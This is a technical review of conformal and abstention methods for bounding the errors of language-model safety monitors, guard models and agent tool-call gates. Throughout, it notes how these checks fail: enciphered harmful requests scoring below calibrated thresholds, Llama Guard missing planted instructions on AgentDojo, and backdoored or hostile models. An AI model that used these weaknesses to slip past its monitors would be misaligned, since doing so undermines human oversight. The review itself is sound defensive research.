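In a common setup, described in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an operator sets the highest acceptable selective risk and a small allowed probability of exceeding it. The method then looks for the rule that answers as often as possible within those limits.

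If the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, moving the threshold traces a curve of selective risk against answer rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the calculation, which sorts the answers from most to least confident and records the error rate after each one. Suppose a model gives ten answers, and the fifth, eighth and tenth most confident are wrong. The error rate is zero if it gives only the top four, 20% if it gives five, 14% if it gives seven and 30% if it gives all ten. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, abstaining would not lower the error rate, which would be about 30% at any threshold.

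A curve drawn from past answers guarantees nothing about new ones. An operator who picks the threshold that did best on a held-out sample will tend to pick one that did well there partly by chance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe abstention requires controlling the error rate among accepted answers as well as ranking answers well. It tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim a conformal guarantee for them.

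### Why ranks are enough

Conformal prediction bases its guarantee on how a new input's score ranks among earlier scores. Suppose a developer uses a fixed detector to score 999 safe prompts, called the calibration set, and then a new safe prompt arrives. If the 1,000 prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks.

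The developer flags a prompt if its score is above the 990th smallest calibration score. A new safe prompt can exceed that score only if it ranks between 991st and 1,000th among all 1,000 scores. Each rank is equally likely, so the detector flags a new safe prompt at most 1% of the time. Ties can only lower this rate, because a tied score is not above the threshold. The 1% limit holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

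The same counting can limit how often a detector misses harmful prompts. Suppose the developer has 99 prompts known to be harmful and flags any new prompt that scores at or above the 5th lowest of their scores. The detector misses a new harmful prompt only if it scores below that threshold, which puts it among the five lowest of 100. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the other 99, this happens at most 5% of the time.

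A detector that gave every prompt a random number would satisfy both limits. With the threshold set on safe prompts, it would flag 1% of them but catch only 1% of harmful ones. With the threshold set on harmful prompts, it would miss only 5% of them, but it would flag 95% of all prompts, including safe ones. A limit on false alarms therefore doesn't limit missed harm. The limit on missed harm covers only harm like the calibration examples. If the 99 prompts are plainly worded requests for weapons, it doesn't cover the same requests in cipher, or an assistant that falsely claims a playlist is ready.

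Computing both thresholds is still useful because it shows whether one threshold can meet both limits. If the 990th smallest safe score is lower than the 5th smallest harmful score, flagging at the harmful threshold meets both. If it is higher, the calibration data don't support any single threshold that meets both, and the operator has to give up one limit or find a better detector.

Both percentages are also averages over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 harmful prompts, about one set in forty gives a threshold whose true miss rate is above 10%. A set can be too small for a strict limit. With 18 harmful prompts, the new prompt has 19 possible ranks, each with a probability of more than 5%, so only a threshold that flags everything guarantees a miss rate of at most 5%.

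### Graded harm and long tasks

A missed insult is less serious than a leaked password. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed, extends the argument from yes-or-no errors to losses between 0 and 1. The loss on each example must never increase as the system becomes more cautious. The operator picks the least cautious setting λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

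where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration examples and α is the limit on the average loss. The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new input. With 99 harmful prompts and a loss of 1 for each miss, the formula allows four misses, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. That gives the same threshold as before.

Selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, does not meet the condition on losses because it can rise as the system becomes more cautious. In the example of ten answers, it rose from 14% to 20% when the system gave five answers instead of seven. Methods that limit selective risk therefore need a different argument.

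Agents raise another difficulty because they take many actions in one task. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses gates that check each tool call before it takes effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the operator wants at most a 5% chance that any forbidden call gets through. Splitting the 5% equally allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 examples of forbidden calls. Ray shows that the operator can instead treat a whole task as one calibration example, with a loss of 1 if the gate lets through any forbidden call. A 5% limit is then possible with as few as 19 tasks, but whole tasks must be exchangeable with future ones.

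### Few errors overall, among answers, or in every group

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 40 wrong. It meets a 5% limit on wrong answers across all questions, because only 4% of the questions led to one. But 40% of its answers were wrong, and that is the error rate that matters to a user who sees only those answers.

A limit on a monitor's overall error rate can be almost worthless. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is wrong on only 0.01% of prompts. Setting a separate limit for each kind of input avoids this problem, as the two thresholds worked out above do for safe and harmful prompts.

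Within each kind, though, the limit still applies only on average. If 1% of safe traffic were in Swahili, a monitor could flag 98.4% of it, as Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis combination did, and still meet a 1% limit overall if it flagged almost no other safe traffic. A developer could calibrate separately for Swahili, but each additional group needs its own examples, at least 99 for a 1% limit, so this can't be done for a kind of failure that nobody foresaw.

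Papers sometimes conflate these guarantees. In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report meeting a 90% coverage target with a system that can give one answer, give a set of candidates or abstain. In conformal prediction, coverage normally means the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. They also count a case as covered when the system abstains and so avoids a wrong guess. In addition, they train the rule that sets the thresholds by rewarding good results on a test set, so the rank argument no longer applies to that test set.

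### Choosing how often to answer

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called conformal abstention. The operator first picks an answer rate, say 50%, then sets the threshold at the matching rank among the calibration questions' uncertainty scores. The rank argument guarantees that the system answers new questions at least that often, and hardly more often if the scores have no ties.

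A second bound concerns the error rate among answers. If c of the n calibration answers are right, and the threshold keeps a fraction 1 − β of the right ones, then

P(right, given that the system answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n,

where 1 − α is the chosen answer rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration answers are right, and a threshold that keeps half of all the answers keeps 75% of the right ones. About 450 of the 500 answers it keeps are right, and the formula gives a bound of 90%.

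This guarantee applies to answered cases, so it is more useful than that of an earlier conformal abstention method from 2024, which limited the joint probability of answering and being wrong. But it is weaker than the guarantee about the answer rate, because the proof treats c/n as the true chance of a right answer when it is only an estimate. With 600 right answers out of 1,000, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. The 90% is therefore better read as a good estimate than as a guaranteed minimum.

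Most of the practical improvement came from a better uncertainty score. Xu's team measured how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge changed the model's internal representation of each token, and trained a small classifier to combine these measurements with the token probabilities. On six question sets, the new score separated Gemma 3 4B's right answers from its wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. The gap was smallest on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where the new score reached 0.72 and perplexity 0.71. On average, 75.0% of the answers the system gave were right, the highest share of any method compared.

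### Choosing an error rate instead

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method for operators who care most about mistakes and would rather fix the error rate and accept whatever answer rate follows. The paper uses "alignment" to mean that an answer matches the reference answer, so the guarantee concerns correctness, not safe behaviour.

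For each candidate threshold, their method counts the calibration answers that the system would give and how many of those are wrong. It then adds a margin for chance. In the simpler of two versions, the upper limit on the error rate is

wrong / answered + √(ln(1/γ) / (2 × answered)),

where γ is the allowed probability that the limit is too low. With 60 errors in 1,000 answers and γ at 5%, the limit is 9.9%, so the threshold passes a 10% target. With 6 errors in 100 answers, the error rate is the same but the limit is 18.2%, and the threshold fails. A second version uses the exact binomial distribution and gives a tighter limit, about 7.4% for the larger sample. The method picks the passing threshold that answers most often. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

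Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on two question sets. They used semantic entropy as the uncertainty score and randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 100 times. The table gives results for five of the models on CommonsenseQA, using the exact version and a 10% target.

| Model | Errors when always answering | Errors among answers given | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 87% |
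| OpenChat 3.5 | 18.2% | 9.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 9.2% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 61% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13% |

All five meet the same target, but Vicuna does so by declining 87% of the questions. For the smaller Vicuna 7B, the method found no threshold in 66 of the 100 splits.

With a target error rate of 5%, the method returned a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only how often the method returns a bad threshold, and returning none counts as a success. When most attempts return none, the few thresholds that are returned may well have passed by luck. The proof also assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the allowed failure probability divided among them. The experiments tried every calibration score at the full failure probability,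 so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

### A limit on false alarms

ConformalGuard limits how often a classifier raises an alarm on legitimate inputs. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to email. They compare each message's suspicion score with those of n legitimate messages and compute

p = (1 + number of legitimate scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Flagging messages with p of 0.01 or less is the same rule as the one for 999 safe prompts. Smaller values of p can trigger stronger responses, from analyst review to automatic blocking. The guarantee limits how many legitimate messages receive each response or a stronger one.

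The researchers calibrated thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming for 1% false positives, and tested them on 3,911 other legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. For comparison, they used thresholds tuned in the ordinary way on a validation set. They fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model, for the task, but only gave instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

| Scorer | False positives, tuned | False positives, conformal | Recall, tuned | Recall, conformal |
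|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With the conformal thresholds, all three models stayed within the limit, but GPT-4o's recall, which the guarantee does not cover, fell sharply. Bista's team say they would reject this scorer for the task.

The large changes come from coarse scores. Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, so many emails were tied and a threshold could move only in big steps. Claude's conformal threshold was the same for targets of 1% and 5%. Ties are probably also why ordinary tuning overshot so far for Claude, since chance could hardly turn 1% into 4% with 1,705 legitimate validation emails. A tuned threshold that treated ties cautiously might have done as well as the conformal one.

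Finer scores helped more than a different way of setting the threshold. Letting GPT-4o's answers vary and averaging three per email raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Recall rose from 28.5% with a single varied answer to 73.2% with the average, while the false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

A single threshold kept to the limit more reliably when the calibration set was larger. With BERT, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% whether the set had 100 emails or 1,000, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

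### When a guard model certifies itself

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) limits the average risk of a language model's output. It checks a response as the model writes it, roughly one statement at a time. If a guard model flags a statement as too risky, the system deletes it and generates another. The researchers then measure the average risk on calibration prompts and add a margin for chance, as Dong and Shinnou do. With high probability, the true average risk is below that sum. The researchers can also test many settings of the system and certify those that stay under a chosen limit.

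The proof bounds only the average risk across responses, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit for each one. An average of 0.05 could mean that every response carries a small risk or that one in twenty is certainly unsafe.

More importantly, the guard model supplies the risk score. If it gives a response a 2% chance of being unsafe, the response counts as 0.02, however harmful it actually is. Feng and colleagues' guard model, trained without examples of insecure code, flagged none of it. A certificate based on that guard model would probably treat insecure code as low-risk. The system also keeps rewriting a response until the guard model scores it as safe enough, which favours responses that the guard model wrongly scores as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the risk estimator.

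They attacked two Llama models with adversarial suffixes on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Every certified setting stayed below the 0.10 limit, as measured by the guard model. The method took about seven seconds per response, or under five when the system stored the guard model's earlier calculations. Generating ten complete responses and keeping the safest took more than forty seconds. These results support the claims about statistics and speed, but human judgments of the responses would be better evidence of safety.

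### Calibration cannot repair a weak score

A detector's threshold sets its trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show the best trade-off any decision rule can achieve. The optimal rule compares each score's probability among forbidden actions with its probability among permitted ones, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios. This gives the fewest false blocks for a given miss rate. No ensemble, wrapper or calibration method that uses the same information can do better.

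Ray tested this on 60 labelled tool calls, using four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 as judges. The table shows the averages when conformal calibration limited missed violations to 10%.

| Judge | AUROC | Violations missed | Permitted calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
| 3B | 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7B | 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32B | 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

All four kept to the limit. The smallest judge, barely better than chance, did so by blocking every call.

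A guard model's score may be strong on one kind of harm and weak on another. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released for general use, caught 85% of violations in the labelled tool calls and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions for an agent, it caught only 54% of the planted instructions and blocked 10% of harmless tasks. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful text transfer only partly to an agent's violations.

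Llama Guard labeled each item either safe or unsafe, with no threshold to adjust. To catch 95% of the planted instructions, an operator would have to block a random 89% of the items it had labeled safe, which would bring the total share of harmless tasks blocked to about 90%.

Giving judges more information can improve the curve, which calibration can't do. In the AgentDojo test, judges saw only the text of each instruction, so they couldn't tell whether a request to send a payment came from the user or from a planted message. In a separate experiment, Ray gave judges pairs of identical actions and changed only whether the instruction came from the trusted user or from a tool's output. The 7B judge ranked the unauthorized version as riskier in 97% of pairs, with ties counting half. The 3B judge scored 56%, and the 0.5B judge was no better than chance.

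Even a good curve doesn't show how a gate will perform in use, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate based on the 3B judge. The gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was present, because a blocked call had led the agent to take different actions. Calls recorded without a gate may therefore not be exchangeable with calls the agent makes when a gate is active.

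## What can still be guaranteed when inputs change?

The rank argument behind conformal prediction assumes that a new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, which is generally not true of inputs outside training coverage. A calibration set of known harms will, almost by definition, not include harms that nobody foresaw.

The threshold set on 99 plainly worded harmful requests limited missed harm to 5%. If enciphered requests all score below those 99, the monitor will miss every one of them. The overall miss rate then depends on how common they are. It can reach 6.9% if they make up 2% of harmful requests, and 52.5% if they make up half. The calibration set contains only plainly worded requests, so it can't be used to estimate how common enciphered ones will be.

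Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, counted how often certified thresholds fail in practice. They had small language models choose among fixed options and aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given. They then changed the data, for example by switching to new subject areas or adding requests that fitted none of the options. When the confidence score was the probability of the most likely option, the error rate under certified thresholds exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. A score trained to predict errors, partly on two other shifted datasets, reduced this to 3 to 5. Saeed and colleagues report these counts instead of a guarantee, which they consider impossible for unseen shifts.

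### Same questions, different settings

The guarantee can also fail when the inputs stay the same, because the scores depend on how the operator runs the model. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision, which can change the scores. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top answer. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the second answer has a probability of 0.23 at a temperature of 2 but only 0.02 at 0.5. If that answer is right, a rule that keeps every answer above 0.2 will include it only at the higher temperature.

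Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect on eight small models in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They calibrated sets of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, then ran the models in four-bit precision at a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, sets calibrated under the same settings contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Sets calibrated under other settings contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% with the worst calibration settings for each model. On CommonsenseQA, the mismatch lowered the average only from 91.2% to 82.7%.

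A cautious operator can calibrate separately under every setting and use the most conservative threshold. This restored the 90% target in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but it made the sets larger. It is feasible for settings because operators know which ones they might use, but they usually can't list the inputs they might receive.

### Reweighting the old examples

If a developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Each calibration example x gets the weight

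w(x) = frequency of x among new inputs / frequency of x among old inputs,

and the rank argument then uses total weight instead of the number of examples. The developer has to estimate the ratio from a sample of new inputs, and the right treatment of any given input must not have changed.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless calibration prompts are in Swahili, and Swahili's share of harmless traffic rises from 1% to 10%. Each Swahili prompt gets a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.91, so the ten Swahili prompts together carry 10% of the total weight, matching their new share of traffic.

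With too few Swahili prompts in the calibration set, the correction is still possible but useless. If only five of the 1,000 calibration prompts were in Swahili, each would have a weight of 20. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor may flag a new prompt only if that prompt and the calibration prompts that score at least as high make up no more than 1% of the total weight. But a new Swahili prompt would make up 20 out of 1,020 by itself, or about 2%, so the monitor could never flag one, however strange it was.

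If the calibration set had no Swahili prompts, the weight would be 0.1 divided by zero, and reweighting the English prompts cannot show how the detector scores Swahili. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, call such gaps blind spots. One of their examples is a medical classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019, which include no cases of COVID-19.

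### Learning from a thumbs-up

Online methods limit the error rate over a long run of inputs without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. They do this by adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. Many need the right answer to every question, but *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers the system gives.

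The ExAUL algorithm starts with 1,000 candidate thresholds and picks one at random for each question. It gives that threshold a penalty based on the result, and is less likely to pick thresholds with high penalties in later rounds. With a 10% target and 30,000 questions, the penalty is about 0.99 for a wrong answer, about 0.11 for an abstention and zero for a right answer. Answering therefore has a lower expected penalty than abstaining only if the chance of error is below about 11%, which is close to the target.

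One piece of feedback can update many thresholds. If the system gives an answer with a confidence of 0.7 and the user marks it wrong, every threshold at or below 0.7 would have produced the same mistake, so ExAUL counts the mistake against all of them. This lets it learn as fast, up to a constant factor, as a method that receives the right answer every time.

The theorem limits how far the error rate among answers can exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier behaviour. This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. For a system that answers nearly everything, it is about 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 questions and 1.3 points after a million, with 95% probability. The bound is looser for a system that abstains often.

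Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on mixtures of two sets of trivia-style questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. A language model with access to the reference answers supplied the feedback. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong over 60,000 questions, where the target was 10%.

| Share of harder questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
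| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The theorem allows even the largest excess. But averaging hides a consistent difference between the two sets. The error rate was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, whatever the mixture.

Safety feedback is also harder to get than feedback on trivia. Someone who asks in cipher how to disable a burglar alarm and gets working instructions will probably give a thumbs-up, and the burglary victim never sees the conversation. Even with perfect feedback, a limit on long-run errors still allows early mistakes, which is acceptable for trivia but not for errors nobody can undo.

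### Limiting a new model with an older one

Some changes come from the developer. A new version of a model answers the same prompts differently, so error rates measured on the old version no longer apply. In this case the developer can compute the ratio of new to old frequencies from the probability that each version gives to any answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to set how far the new version may depart from the old one.

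They start with an older policy π₀ whose average risk is acceptable and cap the new policy π at β times the old probabilities:

capped policy(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

Suppose the old policy asks for confirmation 90% of the time and acts directly 10% of the time, while the new one acts directly 60% of the time. With β = 2, the cap lowers the new policy's probability of acting directly from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves its probability of asking at 0.4. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a 33% chance of acting directly.

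The method chooses β by starting with a strict cap and gradually relaxing it. At each step it estimates the risk from outcomes recorded under the old policy, weighting each outcome by the ratio of the action's capped probability to its old one. If direct actions cause harm 9% of the time and asking never does, the risk is 0.9% under the old policy, 3% with β = 2 and 5.4% with no cap. An operator with a 3% limit would have to stop at or slightly below β = 2, because the method also adds an allowance for a worst-case outcome on the next action.

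The theorem states that the capped policy's average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the chosen limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were replaced. With α = 0.03, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.04. The exact weights are too expensive to compute over many rounds of updates, so in practice Prinster and his co-authors approximate them.

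One experiment used a very small language model to propose sequences in simulated molecular design. Without a cap on violations, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design constraints. The cap kept violations close to the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Such loose limits make sense in design work, where a failed proposal only uses up a trial.

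Most of the requirements are realistic for a deployed language model, because developers have older versions, records of how those versions behaved, and access to the probabilities from both the old and new models. But the guarantee holds only if the prompts still come from the same source as before, and it limits average risk over those prompts. If the old model complied with enciphered requests but its records contain no such requests, capping the new model would preserve the fault.

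### Searching for a rule that disagrees

In a blind spot, there are no old scores to reweight and no older policy known to be safe. PQ learning instead requires a batch of the new inputs, without labels. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced it, using P for the distribution of old inputs and Q for that of new ones. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has five steps:

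1. Train a classifier h on labelled old examples, for instance to choose between helping and refusing.
2. Collect a batch of new inputs.
3. Search for another classifier c that matches h on every old example but disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.
4. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and repeat step 3 on the rest.
5. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

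In the coffee example, h might be "move straight to the mug" and c might be "move to the mug but go around any vase". Both fit the training data. If a tenth of new kitchens have a vase in the way and ε is 5%, the search can find c, and the robot will stop in those kitchens.

The threshold ε keeps Rejectron from abstaining too often. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstaining wherever any two well-fitting classifiers disagree can mean abstaining on every input, even when nothing has changed. Suppose that for every possible prompt, the class contains a rule that calls only that prompt harmful. If all the old examples were harmless, each new prompt has a rule that fits those examples and calls that prompt harmful. Rejectron ignores these rules because each disagrees with h about only one new prompt. If someone sends one such prompt thousands of times, however, the disagreement can exceed ε, and Rejectron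 abstains on that prompt.

Errors stay low because the algorithm cannot stop while h is still wrong on more than ε of the batch. The correct rule fits the old examples, so it is among the candidates in step 3, and it would disagree with h on every input that h gets wrong.

The full theorem covers future inputs as well. With n labelled old examples and n unlabelled new ones, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

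With probability at least 1 − δ, the system answers wrongly on at most a fraction 2ε* of new inputs and abstains on at most a fraction ε* of old ones. The number d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Neither limit controls how often the system abstains on new inputs, and it may abstain on all of them if they have nothing in common with the old ones. The first limit also applies to errors as a share of all new inputs, not of the answers given.

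A related theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the whole batch after inspecting h. This is possible because Rejectron selects where to abstain only after receiving the batch. For the same reason, it cannot assess the first unfamiliar prompt in isolation. A developer could run it on each day's traffic and detect a new kind of input by evening, but the model would already have answered some of those prompts.

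The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did about long summaries. Rejectron searches a class of rules for one that fits the training data but disagrees with the model on new inputs, so it would find such a rule if the class contained one.

### The price of the theorem

The theorem assumes that one rule in the class is correct on both old and new inputs. If even the best rule is wrong on a share η of each, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. When η is 1%, that is roughly 10%, up to a constant factor.

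It also needs a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, ε* is about 10%, so the theorem allows errors on 20% of new inputs. Ten million examples reduce that error rate to 2.3%. A large neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. With a VC dimension of a billion, even an ε* of 10% would take about 25 trillion labelled examples.

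Handling arbitrary change unavoidably requires more training examples. When old and new inputs have the same distribution, the error of ordinary learning falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under arbitrary change, the sum of the error and abstention rates can fall no faster than in proportion to √(d/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 1% takes 100d examples in the first case and 10,000d in the second. Extra unlabelled inputs do not remove this requirement.

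Kalai and Kanade get a better bound by giving each abstention a fixed cost, smaller than that of an error, and minimizing total cost on the new inputs. Their method considers every rule that fits the old data and chooses the abstentions that make the worst case as mild as possible. The expected cost is then at most

(cost of abstaining) × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With a distance of 0.1, d = 10, n = 100,000 and a penalty for abstaining that is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the bound is about 1.4% of the penalty for getting everything wrong. The improvement is possible because the method doesn't separately limit abstentions on old inputs.

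Both methods must also search through a class of classifiers, which can be very slow. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that researchers believe PQ learning takes time exponential in at least the square root of the number of input features, even when every classifier draws a flat boundary between two groups. The paper gives faster algorithms for simple classes, but only if the training data follow a known form such as a normal distribution. A developer could use neural networks in the search, but an ordinary training run might miss a classifier that disagrees, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

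### Stopping before the wrong move

For an agent, abstaining means stopping partway through a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case with a method called SeqRejectron. The method uses demonstrations that record both the situations an expert faced and the actions the expert took. It also needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these only have to show the situations. For example, a company might have dashcam footage of good drivers in a new city without any record of how they steered.

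The method picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations, then a small set of other policies, called validators, that fit them equally well. The agent follows the first policy as long as every validator would make the same move, and stops at the first disagreement.

This could have helped the CoinRun agent. "Run to the right" and "get the coin" both fit the training levels, so both could be in the set. In a new level, they diverge when reaching the coin requires a move other than running right. The agent would stop there rather than at the wall, where the uncertainty signals mostly triggered. But the class would have to include a policy that responds to the coin.

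A small set of validators is enough, by another argument from ranks. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same collection of policies, then by symmetry the challenger has at most one chance in K + 1 of being the only one to diverge first. So at least 95% of the time, 19 validators stop the agent no later than the challenger would. The proof then uses game theory to extend this from a random challenger to any fixed one, including the unknown expert.

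For deterministic policies, the theorem limits both the share of training tasks in which the agent stops and the extra cost it incurs before stopping in the new environment. With n demonstrations and n recordings, both limits fall roughly in proportion to √(log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The limits grow with the total cost a task can incur, but not with its length as such. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length, so a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as many as a one-step task.

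Language models choose their words at random, and the guarantee is weaker for random policies. Such policies normally differ slightly at every step, so the method adds up the differences and stops the agent when the total passes a threshold. Halving the target error requires at least eight times as many demonstrations, compared with four times for deterministic policies. Goel, Pei and Wang know of no efficient way to carry out the search in this case.

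They also analyse what happens if the expert takes over when the agent stops. Their bound then covers the cost of the whole task, so leaving the expert in a hopeless position counts against the agent. The bound still assumes that the expert can handle the new environment, and that recordings of the expert doing so exist before the agent enters it.

### Asking a mentor at a falling rate

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can try a bad action, observe the result and recover. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound, so a 99.9% chance of safety per step leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what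 to do.

The paper first proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It then makes two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard online algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second is that knowledge transfers between similar situations: an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two.

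Under these assumptions, the algorithm's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar situation and asks for help if not, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

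The assumption about distance is the hardest to meet for a language-model agent. "Delete the test database" and "delete the production database" differ by one word, and many embeddings would place them close together, even though the first may be routine and the second disastrous. The theorem requires a measure of distance that separates situations whenever the safe action differs, and building one would solve much of the original problem. The mentor also has to reply before the agent acts, and the result doesn't cover situations in which the mentor would make a catastrophic choice.

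### Consensus among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need neither calibration data nor a mentor. They assume that at least s of k models are safe on a given prompt, though nobody has to know which ones. Their algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

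(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

In one example, two of three models are assumed safe, and the only possible answers are A and B, which is harmful. The two safe models each give A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The third model always answers B.

| Answer | Probability from each model | Chance of being drawn | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Returned in one round |
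|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |

Using a randomly chosen model's answer would return B 40% of the time. With consensus sampling, B makes up 10 of every 55 accepted answers, or about 18%. The algorithm abstains 45% of the time with one round and 4% of the time with up to four.

The theorem applies to any set of harmful answers, even one that nobody can define or recognize. The probability of returning a harmful answer is at most R times the average probability that the s safest models assign to harmful answers. In the example, four rounds give a weak limit of 40%. If each safe model gave B a probability of one in a million, the limit would be four in a million, whatever the third model did.

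Kalai and colleagues tested this on an image generator by adding a source that hid a credit card number in pictures that looked normal. Random mixing would return such a picture a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and by four rounds it had also stopped abstaining. However, the hostile source was easy to catch because it assigned its own pictures a probability of 1 and everything else zero.

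Long answers can make the algorithm abstain too often. Suppose that at each word, two safe models each have a 10% chance of choosing a word the other would never use, and otherwise agree. Over 100 words, their overlap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. The problem largely disappears if the models vote on a short decision, such as whether to help or refuse.

Inputs outside training coverage undermine the assumption that most of the models are safe. Independently developed models may contain different deliberate backdoors, but they are trained on similar web text and often on similar safety data. If an enciphered request falls outside one model's safety training, it probably falls outside the others' too. If two models each comply 90% of the time, their consensus will usually be to comply.

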